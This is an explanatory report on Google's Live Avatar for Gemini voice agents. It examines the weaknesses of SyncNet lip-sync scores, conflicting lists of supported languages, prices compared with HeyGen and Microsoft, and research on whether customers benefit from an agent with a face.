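OmniAvatar's lip-sync score rose as the face it generated deteriorated. Huang and colleagues suspect that losing the face's identity inflated the score, perhaps because the model was less constrained in how it moved the mouth. The score is a poor measure of quality in other ways too.

Papers report two lip-sync scores from SyncNet, a neural network published in 2016 that converts short stretches of sound and mouth video into numbers and measures how far apart they are. SyncNet shifts the sound earlier and later to find the best match. Sync-D is the distance at the best match, so lower is better. Sync-C is the gap between that distance and the median distance across all the shifts, so higher is better. If the best distance is 8 and the median is 15, Sync-D is 8 and Sync-C is 7.

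SyncNet scores a video at the time shift that best matches the lips to the audio. A video whose lips are always a fifth of a second late can therefore still score well, even though a customer would notice the delay. *UUBench* (2026), a benchmark for live spoken interaction, recommends also checking the distance at the original timing.

People also often disagree with these scores. Quignon and colleagues showed people pairs of videos from 17 systems and collected 3,519 judgements of which looked more realistic. The correlation between people's ranking of the systems and the Sync-C ranking was −0.16, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. That is statistically indistinguishable from no relationship. Wav2Lip, an older system, had top SyncNet scores because its developers had trained it against SyncNet, but people rarely preferred its videos.

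That comparison is a little unfair to SyncNet, since people were judging realism in general. In *PVSync*, Stephen, Menon and colleagues (2026) had 180 people rate specifically how well the mouth matched the speech in clips from 13 systems, and Sync-C's correlation with the raters' ranking was still only 0.34. However, the researchers had first corrected any constant delay, which removed the kind of error that SyncNet is best at finding.

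The researchers' own method checks individual sounds, and its correlation was 0.83. In one generated clip, the lips never closed for the "p" in "to play it". People can see such an error, but it lasts only a fraction of a second and hardly changes a score for the whole clip. In a separate test on clips of about half a second, the method caught 70 percent of the mismatches that most viewers had noticed, while Sync-C caught 38 percent at the same rate of false alarms. A single viewer caught 59 percent.

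Good timing isn't enough to make a face look real, either. In the study by Quignon and colleagues, the picture quality of the mouth and the movement of the head predicted people's choices much better than any SyncNet score. *Temporally-Aligned Evaluation for Audio-Driven Talking Head Generation* (2026) likewise found that systems built around the lips led on synchronisation but not on realism. Of the eight systems compared in *Beyond Lip Sync* (2026), the one with the lowest pixel-by-pixel error got few votes. A slightly blurred mouth keeps that error low because it averages several possible shapes, but people prefer a sharp one.

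Likeness scores have a similar weakness, because a frozen copy of the reference picture would score perfectly. Ditto's 0.97 on long videos partly reflects how much of the original picture it keeps. DINOv2 is also a general-purpose image model, so a change in the background or lighting can lower the score even if the face stays the same.

A company considering Live Avatar could learn more from a simple test than from a SyncNet score. It could record the agent reading a sentence full of "p", "b", "m", "f" and "v", then play the recording back slowly. The lips should close fully for the first three sounds, and the lower lip should touch the upper teeth for the other two. Sounds such as "k" and "g" are much less useful because people make them at the back of the mouth. Repeating the test near the end of a ten-minute session would show whether the face has changed since the start.

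## What does support for 97 languages mean?

Google claims Live Avatar can speak 97 languages, match its lips and expressions to each, and switch between them during a conversation without degrading the video. The number probably applies more to the voice model than to the face. Google's lists of supported languages differ, and it doesn't appear to have published lip-sync results for any language.

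*Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar gives Google's AI a face* (2026), gen-ai.news' summary of The Verge's coverage, reports that Google demonstrated two of the 97 languages, English and Japanese. It also reports Google's promise that switching languages causes no "visual drift", which it explains as a worsening match between mouth and sound. The term more commonly refers to a face that gradually stops looking like itself. If Google meant that, the promise is easier to keep, because the known causes of such drift have little to do with language, but it wouldn't cover whether the lips match the speech.

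### Google's conflicting lists

On 10 November, Google Cloud's overview of the Live API still put the number of supported languages at 24, and the same page listed the avatar as a feature of Gemini 3.8 Live. A table in Google Cloud's *Configure language and voice* also had 24 entries, but two of them were American and Indian English, so it covered 23 languages.

The figure of 24 is almost certainly left over from older models. The same line appears in what looks like an earlier version of the Google Cloud overview, which doesn't list avatars among its features. By 4 December, Google Cloud had a longer language page, which describes the 24 entries as common to all Live API models and adds 55 for Gemini 3.8 Live. That makes 79 entries, or 77 languages if English and Norwegian count once each.

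Google's separate guide for the Gemini API gives a total of 99 languages. Its table lists Chinese and Portuguese twice each, and counting each once would give 97. That may be where the advertised number comes from, but this is a guess.

The shorter list isn't simply part of the longer one:

| Where the language appears | Number | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Both lists | 70 | Including English, Japanese, Spanish, Swahili and Urdu |
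| Only the Gemini API guide | 27 | Akan, Assamese, Bosnian, Faroese, Hausa, Irish, Kazakh, Khmer, Kinyarwanda, Kurdish, Kyrgyz, Maltese, Maori, Oromo, Quechua, Romansh, Somali, Southern Sotho, Tajik, Tswana, Turkmen, Uzbek, Welsh, Western Frisian, Wolof, Yoruba, Zulu |
| Only Google Cloud's page | 7 | Haitian Creole, Javanese, Konkani, Latin, Luxembourgish, Maithili, Malagasy |

Businesses most likely get Live Avatar through Google Cloud, so they should plan around the 77 languages on Google Cloud's page and ask Google about any others. The difference matters most in Africa, where people speak ten of the 27 languages missing from that page. It would also matter to a council in Wales, which generally has to offer services in Welsh.

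Neither list mentions Cantonese. The Gemini API guide has entries for simplified and traditional Chinese, but those are writing systems, which suggests that Google first drew up the list for text. Google Cloud's page lists Mandarin, so a hotel in Hong Kong can't assume that the avatar speaks Cantonese, the language of most of its local guests.

Google was also advertising a similar number before it offered an avatar. *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* advertised conversation in more than 90 languages with a voice-only model. Google probably took the number of languages its new voice model could handle and applied it to the whole product.

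The lists may soon change again. On 2 December, *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) announced what looks like the successor to Gemini 3.8 Live, with faster audio and more than 2,000 voices. Google's short description of the announcement doesn't mention avatars. On 4 December, Google Cloud's language page still had no entry for the new model, so Live Avatar was probably still running on Gemini 3.8 Live.

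### Understanding and speaking

An agent needs to understand a customer's language, speak it well, switch to it at the right moment and move its mouth to match the words. A language can be on Google's list even if the agent does some of these things much better than others.

The number of languages Google supports in its speech products varies by task. Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, which turns speech into text, handles over 85 languages, according to Android Authority. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* lists more than 70 for spoken translation. These are separate models, so the lower numbers don't mean that Gemini 3.8 Live fails in the remaining languages. Google may also require better results for some products than others before it lists a language.

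Speech models usually understand a language better when they are trained on more of it. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured this for Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of speech, including 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English. The researchers tested it on FLEURS, a set of Google recordings of people reading sentences in 102 languages. The share of words that Whisper got wrong roughly halved for every 16-fold increase in training data for a language.

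By that rule, a language with 1/256 as much data as another would have four times as many errors. Suppose an agent mishears 5 percent of words in one language and 20 percent in the other. If the errors were independent, it would hear every word of a six-word request correctly about 74 percent of the time in the first language and 26 percent in the second. Whisper also did worse in Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean than the amount of training data predicted, so other factors matter too.

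Speech recognition has improved a lot since 2022, and Gemini 3.8 Live works directly from sound instead of a transcript. Its error rates are probably much lower than those of 2022 systems, but they are unlikely to be equal across all 97 languages.

Problems with the agent's own speech can be harder for a company to notice. In Yoruba, the syllables "ọkọ" can mean husband, hoe or vehicle depending on their pitch. A manager who doesn't speak Yoruba might not notice if the agent used the wrong pitch in a demonstration. In Japanese, hotel staff use polite verb forms with guests, and an agent that left them out would sound rude even if every word was clear.

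A single entry can also cover several varieties of a language. *Unsupported language code en-GB for Gemini 2.5 Native Audio*, a post on Google's forum, describes failed attempts to select British English for that older model and to find a definitive list of what it supported. Google Cloud's page still lists only American and Indian English, although developers can ask for an accent in the agent's instructions. A British accent may not be enough if the agent still uses American vocabulary. The "first floor" is at street level in most American hotels and one floor up in British ones, so the agent could send a guest to the wrong floor.

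Companies can also give the agent a custom voice by supplying a recording of 10 to 20 seconds. Google Cloud recommends two scripts for the recording, both in English. If an employee reads one of them and the agent later speaks Yoruba, the model has to predict how that person would pronounce sounds that aren't in the recording.

### Switching during a conversation

Gemini 3.8 Live chooses its language automatically. Android Police's voice-only test suggests that this works, at least for one person using a few languages.

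Choosing the right language is probably hardest when a guest's reply is short. "No" is a word in English, Spanish and Italian, and a guest who says "danke" to be friendly may not want the rest of the conversation in German. The Gemini API guide says developers can't set the language directly for models with native audio, but Google Cloud's example code sets it to American English. Google Cloud also lets developers restrict the agent to certain languages through its instructions. A hotel whose guests mostly speak four languages would be wise to do this, since the agent would have far fewer wrong languages to choose from.

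### Mouth shapes in different languages

Lip-readers and animators divide speech into visemes, the mouth shapes that people can tell apart by sight. There are fewer visemes than sounds, because many movements of the tongue and throat are hidden. English "p", "b" and "m" share a viseme, so "pat", "bat" and "mat" look almost identical. MPEG-4, a standard that covers animated faces, uses 14 visemes and a neutral face.

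Google's demonstration used English and Japanese, and the word "futon" starts with a different mouth shape in each. An English speaker puts the lower lip against the upper teeth, while a Japanese speaker brings both lips close together and blows between them. The avatar should show this difference when it says the word in each language. The sound lasts about a tenth of a second, or two to three frames at 25 frames a second, so viewers could easily miss a mistake in a short demonstration.

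A more obvious example is the Yoruba "gb", a single sound made by closing the lips and the back of the mouth at the same time. An avatar that treated it as an English "g" would leave its lips open, so its mouth would look wrong twice in the word "gbogbo" ("all").

Even so, a video model doesn't need separate instructions for each language, because many sounds are common to most languages. An avatar that has learned to close its lips for an English "m" can do the same in Yoruba. It's therefore plausible that Live Avatar looks reasonable in all 97 languages, though it may give an unfamiliar sound the mouth shape of the closest sound in its training data.

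Research on animated 3D heads suggests that this risk is real. *MultiTalk* (Sung-Bin, Chae-Yeon and colleagues, 2024) noted that lip-sync gets worse when such systems receive speech in unfamiliar languages, probably because their training data covers too few languages. The researchers collected more than 420 hours of video in 20 languages and trained a model with a separate learned style for each one, to capture mouth movements particular to that language. Google may have far more training video, which would help. But 20 languages is about a fifth of the number Google claims to support, and good video of people speaking Faroese or Wolof is harder to find than good video of people speaking English.

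A separate style for each language could also make switching harder. The system would have to change styles exactly when the voice changes language, or the avatar would speak its first Japanese words with English lip movements. A system that generates lip movements only from the sound avoids this problem.

### Why an English lip-sync score can mislead

SyncNet, the network behind the usual lip-sync scores, was trained on BBC television, so mostly on English. It could give a correct Japanese "fu" a low score because the lips don't touch the teeth. An avatar that wrongly used an English "f" might even score higher. Training a video model to raise its SyncNet score could therefore teach it to use English mouth shapes in every language.

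A good score can mislead as well. In every language, the jaw tends to open for vowels and close for many consonants, and SyncNet can detect that rhythm even in a language it wasn't trained on. An avatar could therefore score well in Yoruba even if it got every "gb" wrong.

One way to correct for this is to score recordings of real people in each language first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that real English speakers score 7.5 and the avatar scores 7.0 in English, while real Yoruba speakers score 5.5 and the avatar scores 5.3 in Yoruba. The avatar's lower score in Yoruba would then mostly reflect SyncNet's limits, because the avatar is closer to real speakers in Yoruba than in English. This comparison still wouldn't catch errors in individual sounds, which requires checking each sound against how it should look in that language.

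### How to test a language

Google could support its claim by publishing separate results for each language. It already has FLEURS, which covers most of the languages on its lists. The results would most likely appear in a model card, which summarizes how a developer designed and evaluated a model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* includes one for the Gemini 3.8 audio models, updated on the day Live Avatar launched. However, results for the voice alone wouldn't show whether the avatar's lip movements match its speech.

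A company can also run its own test, for example by asking native Yoruba speakers to call the agent and complete a real task, such as changing a booking. If the same number of people do the task in English, the company can see which failures are due to the language and which would happen anyway. Ten successful calls would be encouraging but prove little, because an agent that fails a quarter of the time would still pass all ten about 6 percent of the time. The company would need about 60 calls without a failure to be reasonably confident that the true failure rate is below 5 percent.

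To check the avatar's lip movements, the company could write sentences with sounds that are easy to see and particular to the language, such as "gb" in Yoruba or "fu" in Japanese. It could film a native speaker reading them, have the avatar say the same sentences, and ask other native speakers to rate how well the mouth matches the speech in each video. It could also include a few clips with delayed sound to check that the raters are paying attention.

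To test language switching, the company could also compare a ten-minute session that changes language every minute with one of the same length in a single language. If the avatar's face changes equally in both, the cause is the length of the session. If it changes only in the first, Google's claim about switching is wrong for those languages.

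## How does Live Avatar compare with rival services, and what does it cost?

Google charges about 37 cents per minute that Live Avatar speaks, on top of the price of the voice. A company with 10,000 six-minute calls a month could pay roughly $13,300, compared with $2,200 for a voice-only agent. HeyGen can usually add a face to a Gemini voice for less, but its ready-made connection to Gemini gives developers less control.

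### Two ways to put a face on Gemini

A company can buy the voice and face together from Google, or pay a separate service, such as HeyGen's LiveAvatar, to animate Gemini's speech.

With Google's product, a hotel guest's speech goes from their phone to the hotel's server and then to Google, and the agent's speech and video come back the same way. In the setup that LiveAvatar's *Gemini Live Connector* describes, the phone sends the guest's speech to HeyGen, which forwards it to Gemini. Gemini sends its spoken reply to HeyGen, which uses the audio to animate a face and sends the video to the phone.

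HeyGen's route involves another company, but both routes have one stop between the phone and Google, so the network delay could be about the same. Gemini also generates speech faster than it plays, so HeyGen can animate the end of a reply while the guest is still listening to the beginning. The difference in delay probably depends mostly on how quickly each company can produce the first frames. Neither appears to publish a figure, although HeyGen promises "some of the fastest performance on the market" in its *LiveAvatar FAQ*.

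Interruptions are harder to handle when two companies' services work together, because Gemini has to stop talking and HeyGen has to discard any speech it hasn't animated yet. LiveAvatar recently fixed a fault that let the avatar keep speaking after the user interrupted. The fault was in its connection to ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI voices.

The two products also deliver video differently. Google sends MP4 video over a WebSocket, which delivers data in order, so if one piece goes missing, everything behind it has to wait and the face freezes. HeyGen uses WebRTC, a standard for live calls in browsers and apps. WebRTC can skip a piece that arrives too late and lower the picture quality when the connection weakens, so the guest is more likely to see a brief blur than a frozen face.

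This matters most between the hotel's server and the guest's phone, since connections between data centres rarely lose much data. A hotel that buys from Google can use WebRTC there, but it has to set this up itself or use a partner. Google Cloud lists Daily, Twilio, LiveKit and Voximplant as partners that have connected the Live API to WebRTC. It doesn't appear to specify whether their integrations also carry the avatar's video, so a developer would need to check before choosing one.

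### Who controls the agent?

HeyGen's connector has only five settings: the Gemini key, the agent's instructions, the voice, the model and how varied its answers are. It has no setting for listing the tools the agent can use. HeyGen refers developers to Google's documentation for tool calls, but doesn't appear to explain how a tool call would get from Gemini to the hotel's booking system. Without that link, the agent couldn't check guests in, though it could still describe the process.

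The connector's choice of models could also be a problem. In July, it supported Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and an older Gemini 2.5 model. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live can't talk while it waits for a tool, so the avatar would be silent while a guest waited for a slow lookup. Google now calls that model a "legacy preview model" and recommends Gemini 3.8 Live. HeyGen may have added Gemini 3.8 Live since July.

A hotel that connects to Google directly gets new features as soon as Google releases them. For example, Google Cloud now documents a command that replaces Gemini 3.8 Live's instructions and tools during a session, while older models are restricted to those in the first message. The hotel could use this command to give the agent access to payments only after the guest has passed an identity check.

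Developers can also combine the two approaches by connecting their own server to Gemini and sending only the speech to HeyGen. They would control the tools and could use Gemini 3.8 Live, but each reply would pass through an extra server before reaching the guest. HeyGen calls this Lite mode, and its Gemini connector is a simplified version of it.

HeyGen's main advantage is that its avatars don't depend on one company's voice model. If Google raised its prices, a hotel could switch to ElevenLabs and keep the same virtual receptionist. It could also keep Gemini and switch to another avatar. Ravatar's *Gemini Live* describes another avatar service that works with a customer's own Gemini key. Gemini 3.8 Live is the only model on Google Cloud's list that works with Google's avatar.

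However, an agent that depends on two suppliers goes down when either one fails. If Google and HeyGen were each unavailable for 0.1 percent of a 30-day month, at different times, the agent would be down for about 86 minutes, compared with 43 if it used Google alone.

HeyGen also receives the guest's speech and a transcript, so a bank would have to vet how two companies handle its customers' data. HeyGen stores the bank's Gemini key as well, and anyone who stole it could run up charges on the bank's account. The bank could limit those charges by giving HeyGen a separate key with its own spending cap.

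HeyGen's connector takes a key from Google's Gemini API, which has free and paid tiers. For its live translation model, Google uses data from the free tier to improve its products, but not data from the paid tier. A company should check the equivalent terms for the voice model before it connects real customers.

### Faces, languages and limits

HeyGen asks for much more material than Google to make a custom avatar. The customer has to submit a continuous two-minute video of a person listening for 15 seconds, talking for 90 and listening for another 15. The listening segments show HeyGen how the person moves while someone else is talking. Google's system has to generate those movements from a single picture.

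| | Google's Live Avatar | HeyGen's LiveAvatar with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Custom face | One reference image, for approved customers | Two-minute video |
| Video delivery | MP4 over a WebSocket | WebRTC |
| Languages | 97 advertised, about 77 on Google Cloud's list | Depend on the Gemini model |
| Session length | 10 minutes by default | Five minutes on the cheapest paid plan |
| What a company needs | Google Cloud account | HeyGen account and Gemini key |
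| Price of the face | $0.37 per minute of the avatar's speech | About $0.10 per minute of the session |

HeyGen animates whatever sound it receives, so Gemini determines which languages the agent can speak. The lip-sync may not be good in all of them, so a company should test HeyGen's avatar in each language, as it would Google's.

Google's time limits also affect HeyGen's customers. Gemini API sessions are limited to 15 minutes with sound alone and two minutes if the customer also sends video, although developers can extend both. Each session's connection closes after about ten minutes, with about 60 seconds' warning, according to *Limits and specs* from Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. With the connector, HeyGen holds the connection to Gemini, so it would have to reconnect without losing the conversation. A company with long calls should test whether it does.

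Microsoft sells avatars for Voice Live, its service for spoken agents. Microsoft's *AvatarConfig interface* lets developers choose the video's resolution and compression method. Google doesn't let them set either. Microsoft delivers the video over WebRTC by default, and developers can specify servers that help devices connect through a firewall, which would be useful on a hospital's network. Like Google and HeyGen, Microsoft offers custom avatars. It also offers a separate type called a photo avatar.

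### What Google charges

Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists avatar video as a type of output from Gemini 3.8 Live. This confirms that companies pay for the avatar by usage. Google measures usage in tokens and sets a different price for each type:

| Type | Tokens per second | Price per million tokens | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's speech | 25 | $3 | $0.0045 |
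| Agent's speech | 25 | $12 | $0.018 |
| Avatar's video | 6,192 | $1 | $0.37 |

Video is the cheapest per token, but it uses so many tokens that a minute of the avatar's video costs about 20 times as much as a minute of its voice. Google charges for the video only while the avatar is speaking.

The avatar's video probably runs at 24 frames a second, the same as most films. Google doesn't state the frame rate, but it counts an image that a customer sends to the model as 258 tokens, and the video's rate of 6,192 tokens a second is exactly 24 times that.

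The voice costs more than the table suggests because the model reprocesses the conversation so far each time it replies, and Google bills for those tokens again. The avatar's video almost certainly isn't part of this history, since 21 seconds of it would fill the model's 128,000-token limit.

### The bill for 10,000 calls

Suppose a six-minute call has 12 equal exchanges, in each of which the customer and the agent speak for 15 seconds each. Each exchange then contains 750 tokens of speech. The second exchange also includes 750 tokens of earlier speech, the third includes 1,500, and the twelfth includes 8,250. Over the whole call, Google bills for 49,500 tokens of earlier speech, presumably at the audio input price.

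| Item | Calculation for one call | Cost of 10,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's speech | 180 seconds × 25 tokens × $3 per million | $135 |
| Agent's speech | 180 seconds × 25 tokens × $12 per million | $540 |
| Earlier speech | 49,500 tokens × $3 per million | $1,485 |
| **Voice alone** | | **$2,160** |
| Avatar's video | 180 seconds × 6,192 tokens × $1 per million | $11,146 |
| **Voice and avatar** | | **$13,306** |

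The avatar makes each call about six times as expensive, at $1.33 instead of 22 cents.

These totals leave out the agent's written instructions, its reasoning, tool results and transcripts. The instructions would add little, $180 a month if they took up 2,000 tokens and Google billed for them in all 12 exchanges. The company would also have to pay for its own server and possibly a WebRTC partner.

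The cost of the voice depends heavily on how often the speakers take turns. If they split the same six minutes into 24 shorter exchanges, the charge for earlier speech would rise from $1,485 to $3,105. Developers can reduce this charge by limiting how much of the conversation the model keeps, but the agent may then lose what the customer said at the start.

The avatar's cost depends on how long it talks. A 20-second greeting would cost $1,238 a month in video alone, so a company could save a good deal by having the agent say "Hello, how can I help?" instead.

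Google's usage limits could also become a problem at busy times. If the calls were spread evenly over 22 eight-hour days, about six would be in progress at once. Google Cloud allows 5,000 simultaneous sessions per project, but it also limits each project to 4 million tokens a minute. An avatar that talks continuously uses more than 370,000 video tokens a minute. If those count towards the limit, only ten avatars could talk at once, enough for about 20 calls in which the avatar speaks half the time. The limit may date from before Google offered avatars, so a company that expects more than about 20 calls at once should ask Google how it applies.

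### When HeyGen is cheaper

HeyGen sells credits, and its *Introducing LiveAvatar* lists 1,000 of them at $100 on the Essential plan. LiveAvatar's *Credits and Subscriptions* lists extra credits at the same price, ten cents each. The price of extra credits now varies by plan, so a large customer may pay a different rate.

HeyGen says each minute uses one credit in Lite mode and two in Full mode, in which HeyGen also runs the conversation. The 10,000 calls last 60,000 minutes in total, so they would use 60,000 credits in Lite mode and 120,000 in Full mode. In Lite mode, Google bills separately for Gemini. The table is based on the assumption that the voice costs the same as Gemini 3.8 Live on Google's business platform.

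| Option | Face | Voice | Total for 10,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Live, voice only | None | $2,160 | $2,160 |
| HeyGen's Lite mode with Gemini | $6,000 | $2,160 | $8,160 |
| HeyGen's Full mode | Included | Included | $12,000 |
| Google's Live Avatar | $11,146 | $2,160 | $13,306 |

HeyGen charges for the whole session, including the time when the customer is talking, so Google's avatar would be cheaper in calls where it says little. HeyGen's face costs 60 cents for a six-minute call, which would buy 97 seconds of speech from Google's. An agent that mostly listens, such as one taking an insurance claim for a car accident, could easily speak for less time than that, but one explaining how to set up a router probably couldn't.

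Customers who leave the window open also cost HeyGen's clients money. Agora, which provides technology for live calls, lets developers use HeyGen's avatars in its service. By default, the session ends after 120 seconds without activity, according to Agora's *LiveAvatar*. If every caller left without closing the window, those two minutes would add $2,000 to the monthly bill in Lite mode.

The cheapest paid plan wouldn't work for these calls. It costs $19 for 150 credits and allows five simultaneous streams, but its five-minute limit would cut off a six-minute call. Companies on any plan should also decide whether to agree to pay for extra credits, because otherwise LiveAvatar ends sessions in progress when credits run out, which could disconnect a customer in the middle of a booking.

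### Comparing the faces

Features and prices don't show which avatar looks more convincing, and the companies' documentation includes no head-to-head tests. A business could compare them fairly by recording Google's avatar answering a few typical questions, then sending the audio to HeyGen for a similar-looking avatar to speak. The voice and words would be identical, so any preference would come from the picture. HeyGen has offered free users ten credits a month, enough for ten minutes in Lite mode.

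The company could then show both versions to 40 people without telling them which was which. If the avatars were equally good, one of them would still get 27 or more votes about 4 percent of the time, so a result of 22 to 18 would be very weak evidence that one was better. The test wouldn't measure how quickly each avatar responds, so the company would also need to hold live conversations with both on an ordinary mobile connection.

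## Do customers do better with an agent that has a face?

People often like an agent more when it has a face, and say more to it, but there is little evidence that it solves their problems better than one with only a voice. Nobody appears to have published a trial of Live Avatar, so the best evidence comes from experiments with other avatars.

### Google's case and the first reactions

Google claims that a visible agent makes customer service more engaging. McNeal quotes its promise of "enriching conversations for a more comprehensive experience". InternetUA's *Live Avatar від Google* (2026) reports Chang and Zheng's argument that people naturally listen, look and use facial expressions all at once, so a voice alone leaves out part of a normal conversation.

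That argument is weaker for a generated face than for a human one. If a hotel receptionist frowns at the screen, the guest can tell that something may be wrong with the booking, but an avatar's frown may only be a movement that matches its tone of voice.

Several reporters disliked the avatars. Hale at TechRadar and Dent (2026), in *Google adds creepy avatars to Gemini 3.8 live's agents*, both used "creepy" in their headlines the day after the launch. Slashdot joked about Google's "not-creepy-at-all video". The Hungarian article *Arcot kap a Gemini* (PCWPlus, 2026) said the avatar really did seem to speak Gemini's words but found the overall effect rather odd. McNeal was more open to the idea and suggested that people who hate support bots might change their minds.

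These were probably reactions to Google's demonstration, since none of the coverage seems to describe a conversation with the avatar. A reporter watching a clip for flaws will also notice more of them than a hotel guest trying to check in.

Google publishes customer results for its voice agents. Google Cloud quotes an executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, an American lender, who credits an assistant built on an older Gemini audio model with helping to generate over 14,000 loans. This result doesn't show whether a face helps, and even the voice assistant's effect is hard to judge without knowing how many of those loans the company would have made anyway.

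### What counts as better

A face could improve one outcome and leave the others unchanged, or make them worse:

| Outcome | Why an apparent improvement can mislead |
|---|---|
| Liking | A customer can enjoy a conversation that leaves the problem unsolved. |
| Trust | The customer may also believe the agent's wrong answers. |
| Time spent | A longer call can mean interest or difficulty. |
| Problems solved | The agent may close a case that the customer has to reopen later. |
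| Purchases | The customer may buy something unsuitable and return it. |
| Complaints | A fall can mean that customers have given up. |

Long before generated video, Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen (2007), in *A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism*, combined 25 studies that compared interfaces with and without a visible humanlike agent. The agent's presence had significantly larger effects on what people said in questionnaires and interviews than on how well they did a task or what they remembered.

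The faces of that period were much cruder, so the size of the effects may have changed, but the reason for the gap is probably the same. A face can change how a conversation feels without changing what the agent knows, and Gemini 3.8 Live uses the same tools with or without a face. A face could still help indirectly, for example by encouraging customers to explain a problem more fully or keeping them from hanging up.

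Those benefits would have to be large to cover the cost of video in customer support. In the earlier example of six-minute calls, the avatar's video costs about $1.11 a call. If staff have to finish every call the agent can't, at an assumed $6 each, the video would break even only if it helped the agent finish about 19 more calls in every 100. If the voice-only agent failed on 30 in 100, that would mean preventing nearly two-thirds of those failures.

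For sales calls, by contrast, three extra sales per 100 calls would more than cover the cost of the video, assuming $50 in profit per sale. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, a review of research on humanlike technology, links humanlike chatbots to greater trust, satisfaction and intent to purchase. But intent is easier to raise than sales, because people can say yes on a questionnaire without spending any money.

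### Video agents against text

In *Talking Surveys*, Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric (2025) tested a product similar to Live Avatar. They recruited 80 adults in the UK to complete a survey about either their personality or everyday mental slips, such as forgetting why they had walked into a room. An AI agent asked follow-up questions. Half the participants chose one of six HeyGen video avatars and spoke to it, and the other half typed to a chatbot running on the same language model.

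| Average result | Text chatbot | Video avatar |
|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | 14.3 | 29.3 |
| Time spent typing or speaking each answer | 22.0 seconds | 15.3 seconds |
| Clarity of answers, from 0 to 2 | 1.98 | 1.84 |
| Experience with the agent, from 1 to 5 | 4.40 | 4.12 |
| Participants who would rather use the other kind | 3 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

People used twice as many words with the avatar as with text, and in less time, but they didn't enjoy the conversation more. They rated the text agent about a third of a standard deviation higher, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The researchers had planned the sample to detect differences about twice that size, so people may still have liked the avatar a little less.

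Most of the extra words probably came from speaking, since nearly everyone talks faster than they type. The experiment had no group that spoke to a voice alone, so it can't separate the effect of speaking from the effect of the face. Longer answers would also be more useful to an insurer that needs a detailed account of a car accident than to a hotel that mainly needs a booking number.

The preference results are slightly biased against the avatar because the people who typed had only read a description of it. Of those 40 people, 35 wanted to stay with text. Among those who had used the avatar, 13 wanted to keep it and nine had no preference.

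Rosengren, Sachdeva and colleagues (2024) got a better result for the face in *Using Chatbots and Digital Humans to Collect Online Reviews*. People who gave a review to a realistic "digital human" also wrote or said more than chatbot users, and they found the experience more satisfying, effective and efficient. The task may explain some of the difference between the studies. A review is usually short and little can go wrong, while the UK survey took over half an hour, long enough for awkward pauses to become annoying.

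The four experiments in *Less Artificial, More Intelligent* involved customer service, so they are closer to Live Avatar's main use. In one, people tried a commercially available digital human and a chatbot. Most said the digital human was uncanny, robotic or hard to talk to. Across the experiments, people felt more affinity for digital humans than for chatbots but otherwise responded to both similarly.

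At an Nvidia event, Alan Dennis, an Indiana University professor who co-wrote that research, made the bolder claim that digital humans could replace chatbots wherever companies now use them, according to Fierce Network. The experiments suggest that a company could do this without losing much if the conversation works well, but they don't show that customers would get better service.

People can find an avatar more useful without thinking its answers are better. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Training Tool in Clinical Psychology* (2026), 24 participants used both text-based ChatGPT and a HeyGen avatar to practise clinical skills. They rated the avatar significantly more useful, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their ratings of response quality did not differ significantly. Trainee therapists have a good reason to want a face, since their job involves sitting opposite someone,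 but that reason doesn't apply to a customer with a billing question.

### Video agents against a voice

For a company considering Live Avatar, the most relevant comparison is between a voice with a face and the same kind of voice alone, but few experiments have made it.

*Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) compared voice-only emotional support agents with versions that showed a virtual human. On scales from 0 to 10, people gave the voice-only versions an average of 7.5 for trust and 8.15 for effectiveness, and the others 7.05 and 7.2. These are simple averages and the differences may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the face helped. Some people may find it easier to discuss a personal problem when nobody seems to be looking at them.

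By contrast, *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that people generally have a worse experience when an agent has no visible form. It also notes exceptions such as driving, where voice-only agents can help people do the task better.

A business could test this with its own customers by randomly assigning calls to a voice-only agent or the avatar, then checking a week later whether each customer's problem had stayed solved. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 70 to 75 percent in the share of problems that stay solved, it would need about 1,250 calls in each group. The avatar's video for those calls would cost roughly $1,400, which is little compared with the cost of using the avatar for a year if it doesn't help.

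The company should count customers who turn the video off as part of the avatar group. If it dropped them, it would be comparing people who like avatars with everyone else.

It should also check whether any benefit lasts, because a talking face is still a novelty. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), an experiment on persuading people to make greener choices, is a useful model. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four avatars, a text chatbot or no agent, and tested them again about two months later.

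### The uncanny valley

Reporters who called Live Avatar creepy were describing what researchers call the uncanny valley. In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like a robot more as it becomes more humanlike, but that their liking drops sharply when it looks almost human and recovers only when the likeness is nearly perfect. If this holds for avatars, customers could find a cartoon receptionist more pleasant to deal with than one that looks almost human.

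Some of the comments Krajcovic and colleagues collected fit the idea. One person complained of "weird nodding and movement of the head on a loop". Another said the conversation felt fairly natural as long as they didn't look at the screen.

However, experiments that compare realistic faces with stylised ones mostly favour the realistic ones. Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz asked 650 American adults to imagine having a dental implant (*Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, 2026). Each watched a video of aftercare instructions from a real person, a realistic avatar or an animated one. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated their likelihood of following the instructions at 6.52 for the real person, 6.53 for the realistic avatar and 6.27 for the animated one. According to the uncanny valley theory, the realistic avatar should have done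 worst if it still looked slightly wrong.

The participants rated the realistic avatar's appearance below the real person's, but this didn't affect whether they planned to do what it said. Their scores on a five-question quiz were also about the same for every video. Most people got full marks, though, so the quiz may have been too easy to reveal differences in understanding.

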